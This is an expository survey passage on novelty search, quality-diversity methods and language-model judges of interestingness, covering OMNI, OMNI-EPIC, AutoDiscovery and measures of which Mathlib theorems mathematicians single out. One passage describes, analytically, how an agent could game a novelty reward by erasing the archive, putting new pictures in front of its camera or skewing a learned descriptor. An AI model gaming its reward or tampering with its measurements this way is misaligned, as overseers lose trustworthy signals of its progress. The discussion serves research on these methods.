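Novelty search has no goal, but someone still has to decide which differences count as novel. If the descriptor for the robot in the room records only the robot's position, opening the door looks the same as leaning on it. If the descriptor records the angle of the door, opening it counts as novel. If it records the scratch on the block in the robot's gripper, picking up each differently scratched block can count as novel.

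Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, point out that the designer has to know which features affect success, though not how they affect it. In the maze, final position is a strong hint, because the task is to reach a position. When Lehman and Stanley used the fitness score as the descriptor, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. That descriptor does not distinguish places equally far from the goal, even when they are on opposite sides of a wall.

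Other changes did surprisingly little harm. When Lehman and Stanley sampled the robot's position 200 times per run, which gave a descriptor of 400 numbers, performance did not drop significantly. With a descriptor that recorded only which square of a four-by-four grid the robot finished in, the search needed 117,107 evaluations, about three times the usual number, but it still solved the maze reliably.

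Kistemaker and Whiteson explain that a descriptor can safely ignore the differences between two candidates if their descendants have similar prospects. They define prospects as the probability that a descendant will have a given fitness after a given number of mutations. Treating two such candidates as the same saves effort. If their prospects differ, the search may discard the more promising candidate because the other was found first. Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a realistic task, since that would require knowing the fitness of every possible descendant, which would make the search unnecessary.

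### Endless small differences

In a further experiment, Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls of the hard maze, so the robot could drive off into empty space. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs and fitness-based search in 2, a difference that was not significant. A robot could now count as novel by leaving in a slightly different direction, without getting any better at navigating the maze.

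A little geometry shows why open space is so attractive. If n stopping places are spread evenly over an enclosed area A, neighbours are roughly √(A/n) apart. In a room of 100 square metres, this is one metre for 100 places and 10 centimetres for 10,000, and novelty shrinks in proportion. Outside, each candidate can stop a distance d beyond the last one. Its k nearest neighbours are then at distances d, 2d, …, kd, so its novelty is

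ρ = d(k + 1)/2,

however many candidates came before. With d at one metre and k at 9, the novelty is five metres every time.

Walls make the trivial variation smaller but do not end it. Evolutionary selection depends on how candidates rank, so the search keeps favouring the largest differences available even when all of them are tiny. Kistemaker and Whiteson also describe a common version of the archive that lowers ρ_min when too few candidates qualify, and so admits ever finer distinctions. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that their search could go on forever finding robots that stop at slightly different points in a solved maze, and they conclude that "functional complexity alone is not interesting".

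Doncieux and colleagues (2019), in *Novelty search*, argue that in the long run novelty search behaves like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space. This is useful because a designer can't sample behaviours directly. A designer can sample random networks, but many of them may do much the same thing, such as driving into the nearest wall. Novelty search spreads its candidates over the things a robot can do.

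But the sampling is uniform only with respect to the chosen descriptor. Suppose the descriptor records whether the door is open and where the scratch on the robot's block is, out of 1,024 possible positions. Uniform sampling gives equal weight to all 2,048 combinations, so the robot would open the door repeatedly, each time holding a block with the scratch in a different place.

*Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) finds that long after novelty search has reached the limits of the behaviour space, it still produces candidates whose mutated offspring spread widely and evenly over that space. Such candidates could be good starting points for a new task, even if they do nothing new themselves.

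### Adding some standards

The simplest fix is a minimal criterion. Candidates that fail it get a novelty score of zero, and the rest compete on novelty as before. Lehman and Stanley compare this to natural evolution, where organisms can live in very different ways as long as they reproduce. In the maze without outer walls, the criterion could be to stay inside. Kistemaker and Whiteson report that minimal criteria can speed up the search by shrinking the behaviour space. But the criterion has to be achievable from the start. If the robot had to open the door to qualify, every early candidate would probably score zero and the search would choose parents at random.

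Another option is to add the objective back. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) distinguishes pure novelty search from a version that ranks candidates by a weighted sum of novelty and performance. The weights determine how much a deceptive objective can again mislead the search.

Quality-diversity methods look for the best example of each kind of behaviour. The best-known is MAP-Elites, which divides the behaviour space into a grid of cells and keeps one candidate per cell. At each step it picks a stored candidate, changes it slightly and finds the cell that matches the new candidate's behaviour. It stores the new candidate if the cell is empty or if the new candidate performs better than the one already there. A slow robot that walks on one leg can stay in the grid as a starting point for later candidates, because it is never compared with fast robots that walk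 on two.

MAP-Elites also limits trivial variation. If all the scratched blocks fall into the same cell, a new one is kept only if it scores higher on the chosen measure of quality. But the designer has to supply that measure as well as the descriptor and the cell size. With ten divisions per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) finds that as descriptors get longer, more of the grid covers behaviours no robot can produce, and the search discovers fewer stepping stones. Its method has no fixed grid and adapts to the behaviours the search can currently reach.

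Lehman and Stanley (2012), in *Beyond Open-Endedness*, note that a system can pass tests of open-endedness without producing anything impressive, so they try to measure impressiveness directly. They define an artefact as impressive if an observer can easily see that it took significant design effort. From this they derive two rough measures, rarity and the effort needed to recreate the artefact. When applied to evolved pictures, the measures separated the products of different reward schemes in a way that matched intuition.

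By this standard, one more robot that stops at a slightly different point is unimpressive, because it is easy to make another. The skull is impressive, since 20 long runs failed to reproduce it. But something can be difficult to make and have no value. A hash function, for example, turns any text into a row of bits that looks random. Finding a text whose row starts with 40 zeros takes about 1.1 trillion attempts on average, and anyone can check the result in one step. Such a text is rare, hard to find again and clearly took great effort, yet it is worthless. Trying texts at random may not count as design, but rarity and re-creation effort do not distinguish between the two.

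### Learning the descriptor

Because the descriptor matters so much, many researchers now try to learn it from data. AURORA, an established method, trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses a record of each candidate's behaviour into a few numbers and then reconstructs the record from them. AURORA uses those numbers as the descriptor. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) explains that early candidates are less varied than later ones, so AURORA has to keep retraining the autoencoder. Retraining can change the descriptors of candidates already in the archive, and AURORA then has to adjust the distances at which it treats two candidates as different.

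*Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) learns both the descriptor and a grid for it. *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) starts from a policy's occupancy measure, which records how often the policy visits each situation and takes each action there. It compresses these measures and keeps the directions in which behaviour varies most. In several simulated control tasks, the method found varied policies without a hand-made descriptor. *Dominated Novelty Search* also worked with learned descriptors in a variant of a maze task.

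These results show that a system can work without a designer's list of features, but not that the features it learns are the ones that matter. An autoencoder keeps whatever helps it reconstruct its data, so it might ignore a small latch and record a large shadow. According to *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025), hand-made descriptors can miss important relationships, while those from trained classifiers can inherit biases from the training data.

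Other systems take their representation from a large pretrained model. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores each frame of a simulation as one minus its highest similarity to any earlier frame, which is in effect novelty with k set to 1. *Evolving Many Worlds* (2026) uses a hand-made descriptor of simulated ecosystems with k set to 8, and adds a second score based on a pretrained image model because the descriptor ignores shape, layout and colour. The art system in *Cultural Alien Sampler* (2025) measures novelty with both a text model and an image model. The paper acknowledges that this moves the subjective choice into the representation. The system does not treat novelty as a strict objective.

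### Static, codes and a short memory

Lehman and Stanley call novelty search immune to deception because it has no objective that could misdirect it, but it can still raise its novelty score by finding new behaviors that are worthless.

Whether novelty search passes the noise test depends on the descriptor. Suppose the descriptor lists all 10,000 pixels of what the robot sees, and distance is the number of pixels that differ. Two frames of static differ in about 5,000 pixels. Even with a million frames in the archive, the nearest one will differ from a new frame in more than 4,700. If opening the door changes 500 pixels, static will always score as more novel. If the descriptor records only the proportion of white pixels, nearly all frames of static fall between 48% and 52%, so they soon stop scoring as novel. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) warns that optimising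 for novelty alone tends to confuse it with noise, and cites the proposal of Hughes and colleagues to require learnability as well. This requirement would add a learner, which novelty search does not use.

In the manufactured-puzzle test, novelty search doesn't reward solving a code, so the robot gains nothing by inventing one, forgetting it and working it out again. But if the descriptor records the order of the blocks, the robot can earn reward just by putting them in a new arbitrary order, and a thousand distinguishable blocks can be arranged in more than 10^2,500 ways.

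The most obvious way for an agent to tamper with novelty search is to erase the archive, which would make every behaviour count as new again. Limiting the archive's size has a similar but weaker effect, because old behaviours eventually drop out and the search can return to them. Lehman and Stanley tested an archive that kept only the latest 250 entries, and novelty search solved the hard maze in all 40 runs. They suggest that the search may no longer have been able to reach the behaviours that had dropped out. A more capable agent could probably return to them. If the behaviour descriptor came from a camera image, the agent could also hang new pictures in front of the camera. If the descriptor were learned, an agent that produced a lot of one kind of variation could train the autoencoder to give that variation more weight.

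Trivial variation is the biggest problem for novelty search, and it is especially easy to see in tasks written in words. For example, a system that invents mathematics problems can produce a new one by changing the numbers. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) addresses this by using a learned representation to find the three most similar tasks in the archive, then asking a language model whether the new task is different enough to keep.

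## Language models as judges of what is interesting

When a system uses a language model to judge whether a new task is different enough to keep, the model replaces the distance formula used in novelty search. The model becomes the observer that determines which tasks count as interesting. Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness also requires an observer, and whether a system counts as open-ended can depend on which observer is chosen.

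### What the observer is asked to find

Under that definition, artefacts keep getting harder to predict for an observer that has stopped learning, but seeing a longer history makes any given artefact easier to predict. Hughes and colleagues also give a compression-based version that replaces prediction error with the number of bits the observer needs to encode an artefact. They conjecture that the two versions are equivalent under suitable conditions.

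A finite library is not open-ended, however good its articles are. If a system shows the articles in some order, with repeats, to an observer who learns nothing after time t, one of the later articles takes the most bits to encode, and nothing shown after it can take more. Hughes and colleagues therefore allow a system to count as open-ended up to a time horizon. Someone who reads ever harder Wikipedia articles may find them novel and learnable until their memory is full. After that, the reader forgets what a derivative is and finds the article on the chain rule harder, so the sequence stops being learnable. In a narrow subject such as elliptic curve cryptography, the reader would run out of articles first. AdA, an agent that learned to play games in simulated 3D worlds with 25 billion task variants, stopped producing much novelty after about a month of training.

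The two conditions do not say how much harder later artefacts have to become, or why. Imagine static on a growing screen, with one pixel in the first frame, two in the second and so on, where every pixel is white with the same unknown probability. Later frames take more bits because they have more pixels. A longer history improves the estimate of the probability and so shortens each frame by a tiny amount. On average, both conditions hold for ever, although there is only one number to learn. If the loss is the average error per pixel instead of the total, later frames are no harder than earlier ones and the screen fails. (This example is an inference from the definition and does not come from the paper.)

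The choice of loss matters in the compression version too, because Hughes and colleagues allow the encoding to be inexact as long as the loss stays below a threshold. If the loss ignores scratches, every block after the first takes no extra bits to encode. In their example, a research student reading another laboratory's papers ignores the font and studies the new method. They require the observer to fix the loss in advance, without knowing the system. Otherwise the observer could discard the system's artefacts and invent its own, as novel and learnable as it liked.

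Other researchers have adopted the definition. *ROTATE* (2025) uses it to argue that a method for training agents to work with unfamiliar teammates is open-ended, and *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) bases its safety analysis on the same definition.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They replace the observer with a reward and ask how much the agent has to know to earn it. If θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, the "bit-equivalent" of an expected reward ρ is

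B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) for which the action A earns at least ρ on average,

where I(θ; A) is the mutual information, or how much the choice of action depends on those facts. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent of its rewards grow in proportion to time.

Suppose the robot can earn reward only by choosing one of 1,000 doors. Naming a door takes at most about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), so the environment is not open-ended, however much there is to learn about the doors. Zhu and Van Roy's open-ended example amounts to an endless row of switches. Each switch changes the reward by a hidden amount that averages −1, with a standard deviation of 1. Turning on an unknown switch usually lowers the reward, but about 16% of the switches raise it, and the agent can keep finding more of them.

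This definition gives no credit for static or scratches unless they help the agent earn more reward. But it requires a source of reward, and an open-ended system has no outside task to provide one. Hughes and colleagues suggest asking people to rate the artefacts, asking a language model to rate them, or training a new model on the artefacts as they arrive.

### OMNI

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) built OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness) around the second suggestion. Two of them, Lehman and Stanley, had developed novelty search, and *OMNI* accepts that simple formulas for novelty and curiosity have led to pathological results. It also argues that learning progress is not enough, because an agent could make real progress by learning to arrange silverware in one slightly new pattern after another. People can often see that such tasks are pointless even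 if they cannot define "interesting". They also write about what they find interesting or boring, so Zhang and colleagues expected a model trained on human writing to have absorbed some of this judgement.

OMNI first measures learning progress on each task, much as the Minecraft curriculum did, but adjusts each success rate for what a randomly acting agent would achieve. It then gives a language model a description of the environment, the tasks the agent already does well and the tasks to judge. The instructions say that the agent should learn as many "interestingly different" skills as possible, and the prompt includes examples of good choices. The system multiplies the weight of every task judged boring by 0.001. If LPᵢ is the learning progress on task i, and mᵢ is 1 for an interesting task and 0.001 for a boring one, the chance of practising task i is

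pᵢ = mᵢ LPᵢ / Σⱼ mⱼ LPⱼ.

A boring task therefore needs a thousand times as much learning progress to get the same amount of practice as an interesting one. If the agent is making no progress on a task, the task's weight is zero whether the language model labels it interesting or boring.

The first test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues chose 15 of its tasks as interesting, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe. They added 90 repetitive tasks, such as collecting two, three or ten pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed, which stood for tasks far beyond its current ability. Only 1.3% of the tasks were therefore interesting. If the agent made equal progress on all 105 feasible tasks, a curriculum based on learning progress would devote 14% of its practice to the interesting ones. If the language model also judged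 every task correctly, using its judgements would raise that share to 99.4%.

The second environment, BabyAI, is a small grid of rooms where the agent follows written instructions, such as going to an object and then opening a door. Each task is a sequence of up to five instructions, drawn from four kinds, which gives 1,364 tasks. The third, AI2-THOR, is a realistic 3D kitchen with no fixed list of tasks.

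One baseline sampled tasks uniformly, and the other used learning progress alone. The figures below are medians over ten runs of each method in each environment. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time in the first two environments, or at least 60% in the kitchen.

| Environment | Result | Uniform sampling | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
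| Crafter | Feasible tasks learned, out of 105 | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter | Average success on interesting tasks | 10% | 52% | 78% |
| BabyAI | Tasks learned, out of 1,364 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| BabyAI | Average success on all tasks | 0.47% | 0.59% | 0.75% |
| AI2-THOR | Tasks learned | 0 | 2 | 13 |

OMNI's advantage over learning progress was statistically significant in all three environments. In Crafter, OMNI even learned more of the repetitive tasks, about 68 compared with 46 for learning progress, although it rarely practised them directly. This is probably because harder tasks depend on simpler ones. An agent learning to make tools, for example, has to gather wood several times.

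These results support the method, but they mainly test whether the model can recognise repetition. They don't show that it could choose between two tasks that are both new. In Crafter, Zhang and colleagues decided in advance that the 15 tasks were interesting and the numerical repeats were not. The model recognised the repeats almost perfectly, and *OMNI* reports that replacing it with an oracle that had the right answers made almost no difference. The method also worked when the boring tasks were combinations of interesting ones, or the same tasks in different words ("gather wood" for "collect wood"). Recognising such repeats is useful, and a distance formula might not handle the synonyms well.

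In the kitchen, GPT-4 had to invent tasks based on what the agent could and could not yet do, and write code to check whether the agent had completed them. The baselines instead received random sequences of up to ten conditions, such as putting a potato in the sink and then slicing the bread. Most of these sequences were too hard, so the comparison does not show whether OMNI did better because its tasks were more interesting or just because they were easier.

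GPT-4 also judged difficulty imperfectly. In one example, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but could not yet pick up the apple. GPT-4 reasoned that the agent should try simple interactions, but then suggested slicing the potato with the knife.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest using the language model to judge learning progress. Suppose an agent has learned to handle many delicate objects but has never managed to peel an egg. Its success rate on eggs has stayed at zero, so the usual estimate gives no reason to keep practicing. A language model might predict from the agent's other skills that it is nearly ready to succeed. This would address Herrmann and Schmidhuber's complaint that ordinary measures detect progress only after training. Zhang and colleagues describe their results on this as preliminary.

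### Writing the tasks as code

OMNI could choose only tasks that its environments already supported. In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) had language models write the environments as well. They wanted a system that could create any learning task a computer can simulate, but they used one physics simulator and a wheeled robot that could move, turn and jump.

OMNI-EPIC keeps an archive of tasks the robot has learned or failed, starting with three descriptions written by hand. In each round, the system picks an archived task at random, finds similar ones and shows them all to a language model, which proposes a new task in plain language. Another call to a language model turns the proposal into Python code that builds the scene, updates it as the robot moves, calculates the reward and determines when an attempt is over. If the code does not run, the model receives the error message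 and can try up to five times to fix the code.

A language model then does a second check for interestingness, comparing the finished task with the most similar ones in the archive and discarding it if it is not interestingly new. Faldor and colleagues compare this to researchers who read a few papers, have an idea and then search the literature to see whether somebody has already published it. They also think models are better at judging ideas than at producing them.

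If the task is kept, the robot starts training from the skills it learned on the closest task it has mastered. A function written by a language model then checks whether the robot has completed the new task. The researchers had hoped to use a vision-language model for this check, but found that such models were not accurate enough. For "run forward", the function might test whether the robot has passed a certain point, while the reward also encourages speed and a natural gait. The robot trains only on the reward, which makes the checking function harder to exploit. If the robot fails, the system can simplify the task or change its reward and try again. If it still fails after a limited number of retries, the system records the task as failed.

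In one of five short runs, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the judge rejected another as uninteresting. After the robot had learned to cross one bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the system combined the two in a new task, which the robot also learned. When the robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the box.

Faldor and colleagues also did a longer run of 200 rounds without training the robot, assuming that it could learn every task. The tasks involved bridges, ball-kicking, deliveries, buttons, levers and moving obstacles, and they included clusters of close variants. In several, for example, the robot had to fetch an object and bring it back, but the buildings, number of objects or time limits differed. Faldor and colleagues regard these as interesting variations that could make an agent more robust. A stricter judge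 might have rejected some of them, and the archive doesn't show which judgment would be right.

In the human evaluation, fifty people judged whether the robot had completed its task, and their answers agreed with the success detector's in 72.7% of cases. This figure therefore does not measure whether the tasks were interesting.

The evidence on interestingness comes from two comparisons. The system produced a significantly narrower range of tasks without the archive, and also without the instructions and checks about interestingness. But each version had only three runs. Even if all three runs of the full system beat all three of another version, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20.

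The other comparison counted tasks that were neither too hard nor too easy, were eventually solved by the system, and were classified as interesting by a language model given the archive. The full system scored significantly higher over five runs per version, and its count was still rising at the end. But the measure favours the full system, which had already used a language model to select interesting tasks. The result would be more convincing if people had judged the tasks, or at least a model that classifies them differently.

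### From robot tasks to research ideas

More recent systems also generate tasks but use different guidance. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes DiCode, which also writes environments as code. DiCode plans sequences of environments that bridge gaps in an agent's skills, whereas the paper describes OMNI-EPIC as looking for isolated interesting behaviours. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) has a model look at how trained agents behave before setting the next tasks. This second paper notes that OMNI-EPIC needs a simulator whose environments can be written in code, which many domains lack.

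In other systems, the artefacts are images or facts about a model. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) looks for simulations that keep producing images unlike their earlier ones. It measures similarity in the representation of a vision-language model, which stands in for a human observer, rather than asking the model for a judgement. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) uses one model as a scientist, which invents tasks for another model and refines them in search of interesting or surprising results.

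Research agents judge ideas that nobody has tested yet. *The AI Scientist* (2024), an early and influential example, prompts a language model to act as an ambitious PhD student who wants to publish, shows it the ideas it has already had and asks for another. The model must rate each new idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. It gives these ratings in the same answer as the idea, so they are not an independent check. Hughes and colleagues allow a system to be its own observer, and call it a proxy observer if it uses the feedback to improve itself. One of their examples is AlphaGo, which learned Go by playing against itself. But AlphaGo had wins and losses to learn from, and a model rating untested ideas has no such result to show that a rating was too high.

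Such ratings remain common. According to *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026), systems that generate research ideas are selected by a model's ratings of novelty and quality, or by how similar their ideas are to later papers. Researchers could use a better score if they knew which ideas were true, but that requires testing them. The paper avoids this problem by using hypotheses about two machine-learning benchmarks. Unlike most fields, these benchmarks already have complete tables of results, so every claim can be checked exactly.

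*AlphaIdeaBench* (2026) notes that each idea-generating system usually comes with its own prompt and its own judge. It tested eight systems with the same strong language model, research context and budget. Nearly all the proposals scored close to the maximum for validity and feasibility, so the ranking depended mostly on the judge's novelty scores. The judge's assessment of novelty may therefore matter more as proposals get more polished, but novelty is difficult to judge. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) finds that models give reasons similar to those of human experts but quite different scores.

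*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) let a language-model agent set its own goals over a long period. The agent repeated tasks, was very sensitive to the wording of its prompt and failed to recognise what was worth storing for later. Current models may do better, but judging one task when asked is a different skill from choosing a good series of tasks. The paper suggests training models directly to choose their own tasks well.

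### Measuring a model's surprise

In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) describe a research agent that measures how far an experiment changes a language model's beliefs. This is the information gain of the earlier theory, with the language model as the learner. They do not ask the model whether a hypothesis is interesting. They argue that this question is too subjective, since even scientists often disagree about it, and that an automatic substitute for an unreliable human judgement will be unreliable too.

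The agent receives a dataset but no research question. It proposes a hypothesis and asks the model n times whether it is true. It then writes and runs code to test the hypothesis, shows the model the result and asks another n times. If the model answered "true" k times before the experiment and k′ times after it, the estimated beliefs are

before = (1 + k) / (2 + n),

after = (1 + k + k′) / (2 + 2n).

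The agent is rewarded if these two numbers fall on opposite sides of one half. With ten answers each time, a drop from eight to one changes the estimate from 0.75 to 0.45, so the result counts as a surprise. A rise from six to ten changes it from 0.58 to 0.77 and earns no reward, although the model has become much more certain. The agent arranges its hypotheses in a tree and spends more time on branches that have produced surprises, while still trying neglected ones.

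Agarwal and colleagues ran the agent on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods. This is a fair comparison of search methods, but it does not test the measure, because every method was used to search for the same kind of surprise. The human study is more informative on that point. Experts reviewed over 500 hypotheses and were surprised by about two-thirds of the discoveries that had surprised the model.

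The reward's definition has a weakness. If the model answers "true" exactly half the time, its first estimate is one half, and any change counts as a surprise. A question on which the model has no opinion therefore earns a reward whatever the answer. A large dataset contains many arbitrary comparisons that, like the scratches on the blocks, are true and unknown but not worth knowing. The experts' scores don't solve this problem either, since a fact can surprise an expert and still be useless.

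AutoDiscovery also records the model's starting belief about each hypothesis without giving it the results of earlier experiments. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that the starting belief should reflect those results, because otherwise the agent could count several versions of the same discovery as surprising. AutoDiscovery merges equivalent hypotheses only after the search ends, so the search can still put effort into duplicates. In the later paper, updating the starting beliefs with earlier evidence brought them closer to the experimental results.

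### Is human taste the right standard?

Part of the argument for using a language model as a judge is that nothing else has worked. Every formula so far rewards something that people would recognise as pointless without needing a formula. Zhang and colleagues borrow the phrase "I know it when I see it" from Potter Stewart, a US Supreme Court justice. A language model can apply this kind of judgement thousands of times a day, to tasks no designer anticipated. It can also generate explanations, for example that two differently worded tasks are the same or that a new task might lead to others.

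Hughes and colleagues also consider human observers the most important ones for safety, because they want open-ended systems to produce things that people can understand and benefit from. A superhuman system with a better memory might still find its own work novel and learnable long after people could no longer follow it.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI works in practice but doubt that it will generalise. They think it selects for what a human would want to learn next, which may not be what helps a machine. People and current AI systems know different things and learn in different ways. A person might be bored after two of the thousand blocks, while a robot with a badly calibrated gripper could benefit from a hundred more. The same robot might gain nothing from an arithmetic puzzle that a child would enjoy.

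This objection applies less to the original OMNI than to its successors. OMNI practised a task only if measurements showed that the agent's success rate was changing, so it used human taste only to choose among tasks the agent was learning. In OMNI-EPIC, the language model also has to predict which tasks will be learnable, and the system checks only afterwards whether the robot succeeded. An agent that rates its own research ideas may never get such a check. Measuring the learner directly seems a good way to limit the damage from a mistaken judge, but it requires some training on each task first.

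Herrmann and Schmidhuber also point out that a language model has no privileged view of what it could still learn. It cannot inspect its own weights to see which regularities are missing, so when asked which of two textbooks would improve it more, it has to answer from general knowledge, much as an outsider would. AutoDiscovery gets a little closer to introspection because it samples the model's beliefs instead of asking for an opinion about them. But those beliefs change because the result is in the prompt, not because the model has been trained on it, and the agent still has to run the experiment before it can measure the change.

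Faldor and colleagues are most sceptical of language-model judges in fields where human intuition has little to offer. AlphaGo found winning moves that professionals would rarely have considered, and it could keep them because its results in play showed that they worked. A judge trained on professionals' taste might have rejected them. Faldor and colleagues hope that a language model will generalise well beyond human data if it can see a growing archive of discoveries, but they say that this remains to be studied. They also cannot rule out that OMNI-EPIC's environments resemble ones in its model's training data, although they found no matches online.

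Herrmann and Schmidhuber allow that general intelligences, human or artificial, may eventually share one idea of what is interesting, but they see no reason to assume that today's language models are already close to it. Agarwal and colleagues stress that people do not share one idea either. Training on human writing therefore gives a model a mixture of tastes rather than a standard that everyone accepts. If many systems relied on the same mixture, they might all pursue similar ideas. *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (2026) cites a related finding that generative AI can make individual work more creative while making a group's work less varied.

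The two sides have partly different goals. Someone who wants mathematics that mathematicians will read, or pictures that people will enjoy, has good reason to use human taste, and what the machine itself learns doesn't matter for that purpose. For a system meant to improve itself, human taste is only a proxy for what the system can learn. The proxy may work well while the system is learning things that people already know, but there is less reason to trust it after that.

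## How well computed measures and model judges match human choices

If human taste is the standard, a measure of interestingness should at least agree with choices people have already made. Researchers can test this without a learning agent by having a formula or a language model rank a fixed set of items, then comparing the ranking with a record of what people chose. This is the easiest test of a measure because no one is trying to raise the score.

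Mathematics suits this test better than most fields. Proof assistants, which are programs that check each step of a proof, record a theorem's statement, its proof and the earlier results the proof depends on explicitly enough for a computer to count them. Mathlib, the main library for the proof assistant Lean, holds hundreds of thousands of definitions and theorems. Lean has checked every proof, so a judge has no reason to mark a theorem down because it might be false.

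### Interest as compression

Bengio and Malkin (2024), in *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, ask what an AI mathematician should aim for if nobody tells it which theorems are interesting. They propose a small library of theorems from which many other provable statements follow in a few steps. A new theorem is useful if adding it to the library brings many more provable statements within k steps while adding few bits.

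In theory, this objective handles trivial variation well. An ugly variant of a known theorem adds bits without bringing any other statement closer to proof, and joining ten theorems with "and" saves no bits, because the result is as long as the ten together. Bengio and Whitammer also expect that the truth of a useful theorem will often surprise the learner. But they say the full objective would take too much computation, and suggest approximations such as counting how often later proofs use a theorem.

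Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, argue that compression through nested definitions distinguishes the mathematics people value from other valid deductions. They treat a proof as a string of symbols and a definition as a macro, a short name for a longer string. Their simplest example is place notation. Writing 999 as a row of ones takes 999 symbols. With macros for ten and a hundred, it takes 27 symbols (nine hundreds, nine tens and nine ones), and each further macro extends the range of numbers that can be written this way tenfold.

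Strings in which order matters are much harder to compress. There are 2^1,000 strings of 1,000 letters over a two-letter alphabet, so identifying one takes 1,000 bits. A reference to one of a million macros supplies about 20 bits, so most of these strings still need at least 50 references. Aksenov and colleagues prove that if the number of macros of each length grows only polynomially with the length, macros extend the reach of such a language by no more than a constant factor.

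Aksenov and colleagues then measured two lengths for items in Mathlib. An item's wrapped length is the number of tokens in its own text, and its unwrapped length is the number of primitive symbols left after expanding every reference. Wrapped length stays roughly constant however deeply the definitions nest, while unwrapped length about doubles with each level and reaches about 10^104 symbols for the longest item. This pattern resembles place notation rather than arbitrary strings. They therefore suggest scoring a theorem by how large a proof lies behind its short statement, or by how much definitions shorten it. A refinement uses PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages by their links, to credit results that support other valuable ones.

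The doubling describes the library as a whole, though, and would also appear in a pointless series of definitions in which each new term means "the previous term twice". It therefore cannot establish that mathematicians prefer the more compressible theorems within the library. *Flood and Harvest* (2026), which borrows the two string models for a case study, argues that generating valuable mathematics also requires generating trivia, and the two must then be told apart. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) shares the compression view and, by Gangloff's account, proposes that a discovering agent justify its selections, for instance by how much a result shortens other proofs.

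### What mathematicians single out

Gangloff compared such measures with selections mathematicians had actually made. The data are 237,115 hand-written theorems from Mathlib and three records of human choice:

- Contributors list the main results of a file in its documentation, which marks 3,205 theorems.
- Curators maintain four lists alongside Mathlib, including 100 famous theorems and an undergraduate curriculum.
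- The documentation of 1,684 theorems gives them a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem".

The records overlap little. Among theorems that appear in at least one of any two records, only 3% to 10% appear in both.

Gangloff described each theorem by 15 features that are available as soon as someone has proved it. They include the length of the statement, how poorly a language model predicts its text, how much it differs from earlier results, the length of the proof relative to the statement, the longest chain of results beneath it, and how evenly the results it uses are spread over subfields. Another group of features covers later use. One of these is a form of compression gain. If u later proofs use a theorem, stating it once instead of repeating its proof saves

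(u − 1) · |proof| − |statement|

symbols. A theorem with a 40-symbol statement and a 500-symbol proof that six other proofs use would save 2,460.

Each feature φₖ enters as a percentile within the theorem's subfield. A logistic regression then fits one weight wₖ per feature, plus a constant b, so that

P(people single out x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b − Σₖ wₖφₖ(x))).

Gangloff always tested the weights on files that had played no part in fitting them.

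The main model judge was Qwen2.5-32B, which rated each theorem from 0 for a routine lemma to 9 for a famous landmark. Gangloff averaged the digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, so 60% on 2 and 40% on 5 would give a score of 3.2. A placeholder hid each theorem's name. Unlike the feature weights, the judge was not trained on the human selections.

The results are AUROC values (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC here is the probability that a theorem people singled out ranks above a theorem from the same subfield that they didn't single out. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. For example, if two main results score 9 and 5, and three ordinary lemmas score 7, 4 and 2, the main result scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

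| Predictor | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of results beneath | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later use | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All features available at proof | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Judge shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

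The features scored higher than the judge in all three columns, but they drew on the proof, which the judge was not given. Gangloff therefore gave the judge both statement and proof for about 24,000 theorems. On these theorems, the judge scored 0.761 for main results and the features 0.748, a difference within the margin of error. The two also tied on named theorems, but the judge scored clearly higher on curated lists, at 0.820 against 0.775. Combining them raised the score for main results to 0.790. A larger judge, Llama-3.1-70B, ranked theorems much as the smaller one did. Both models date from 2024, so current models might do better.

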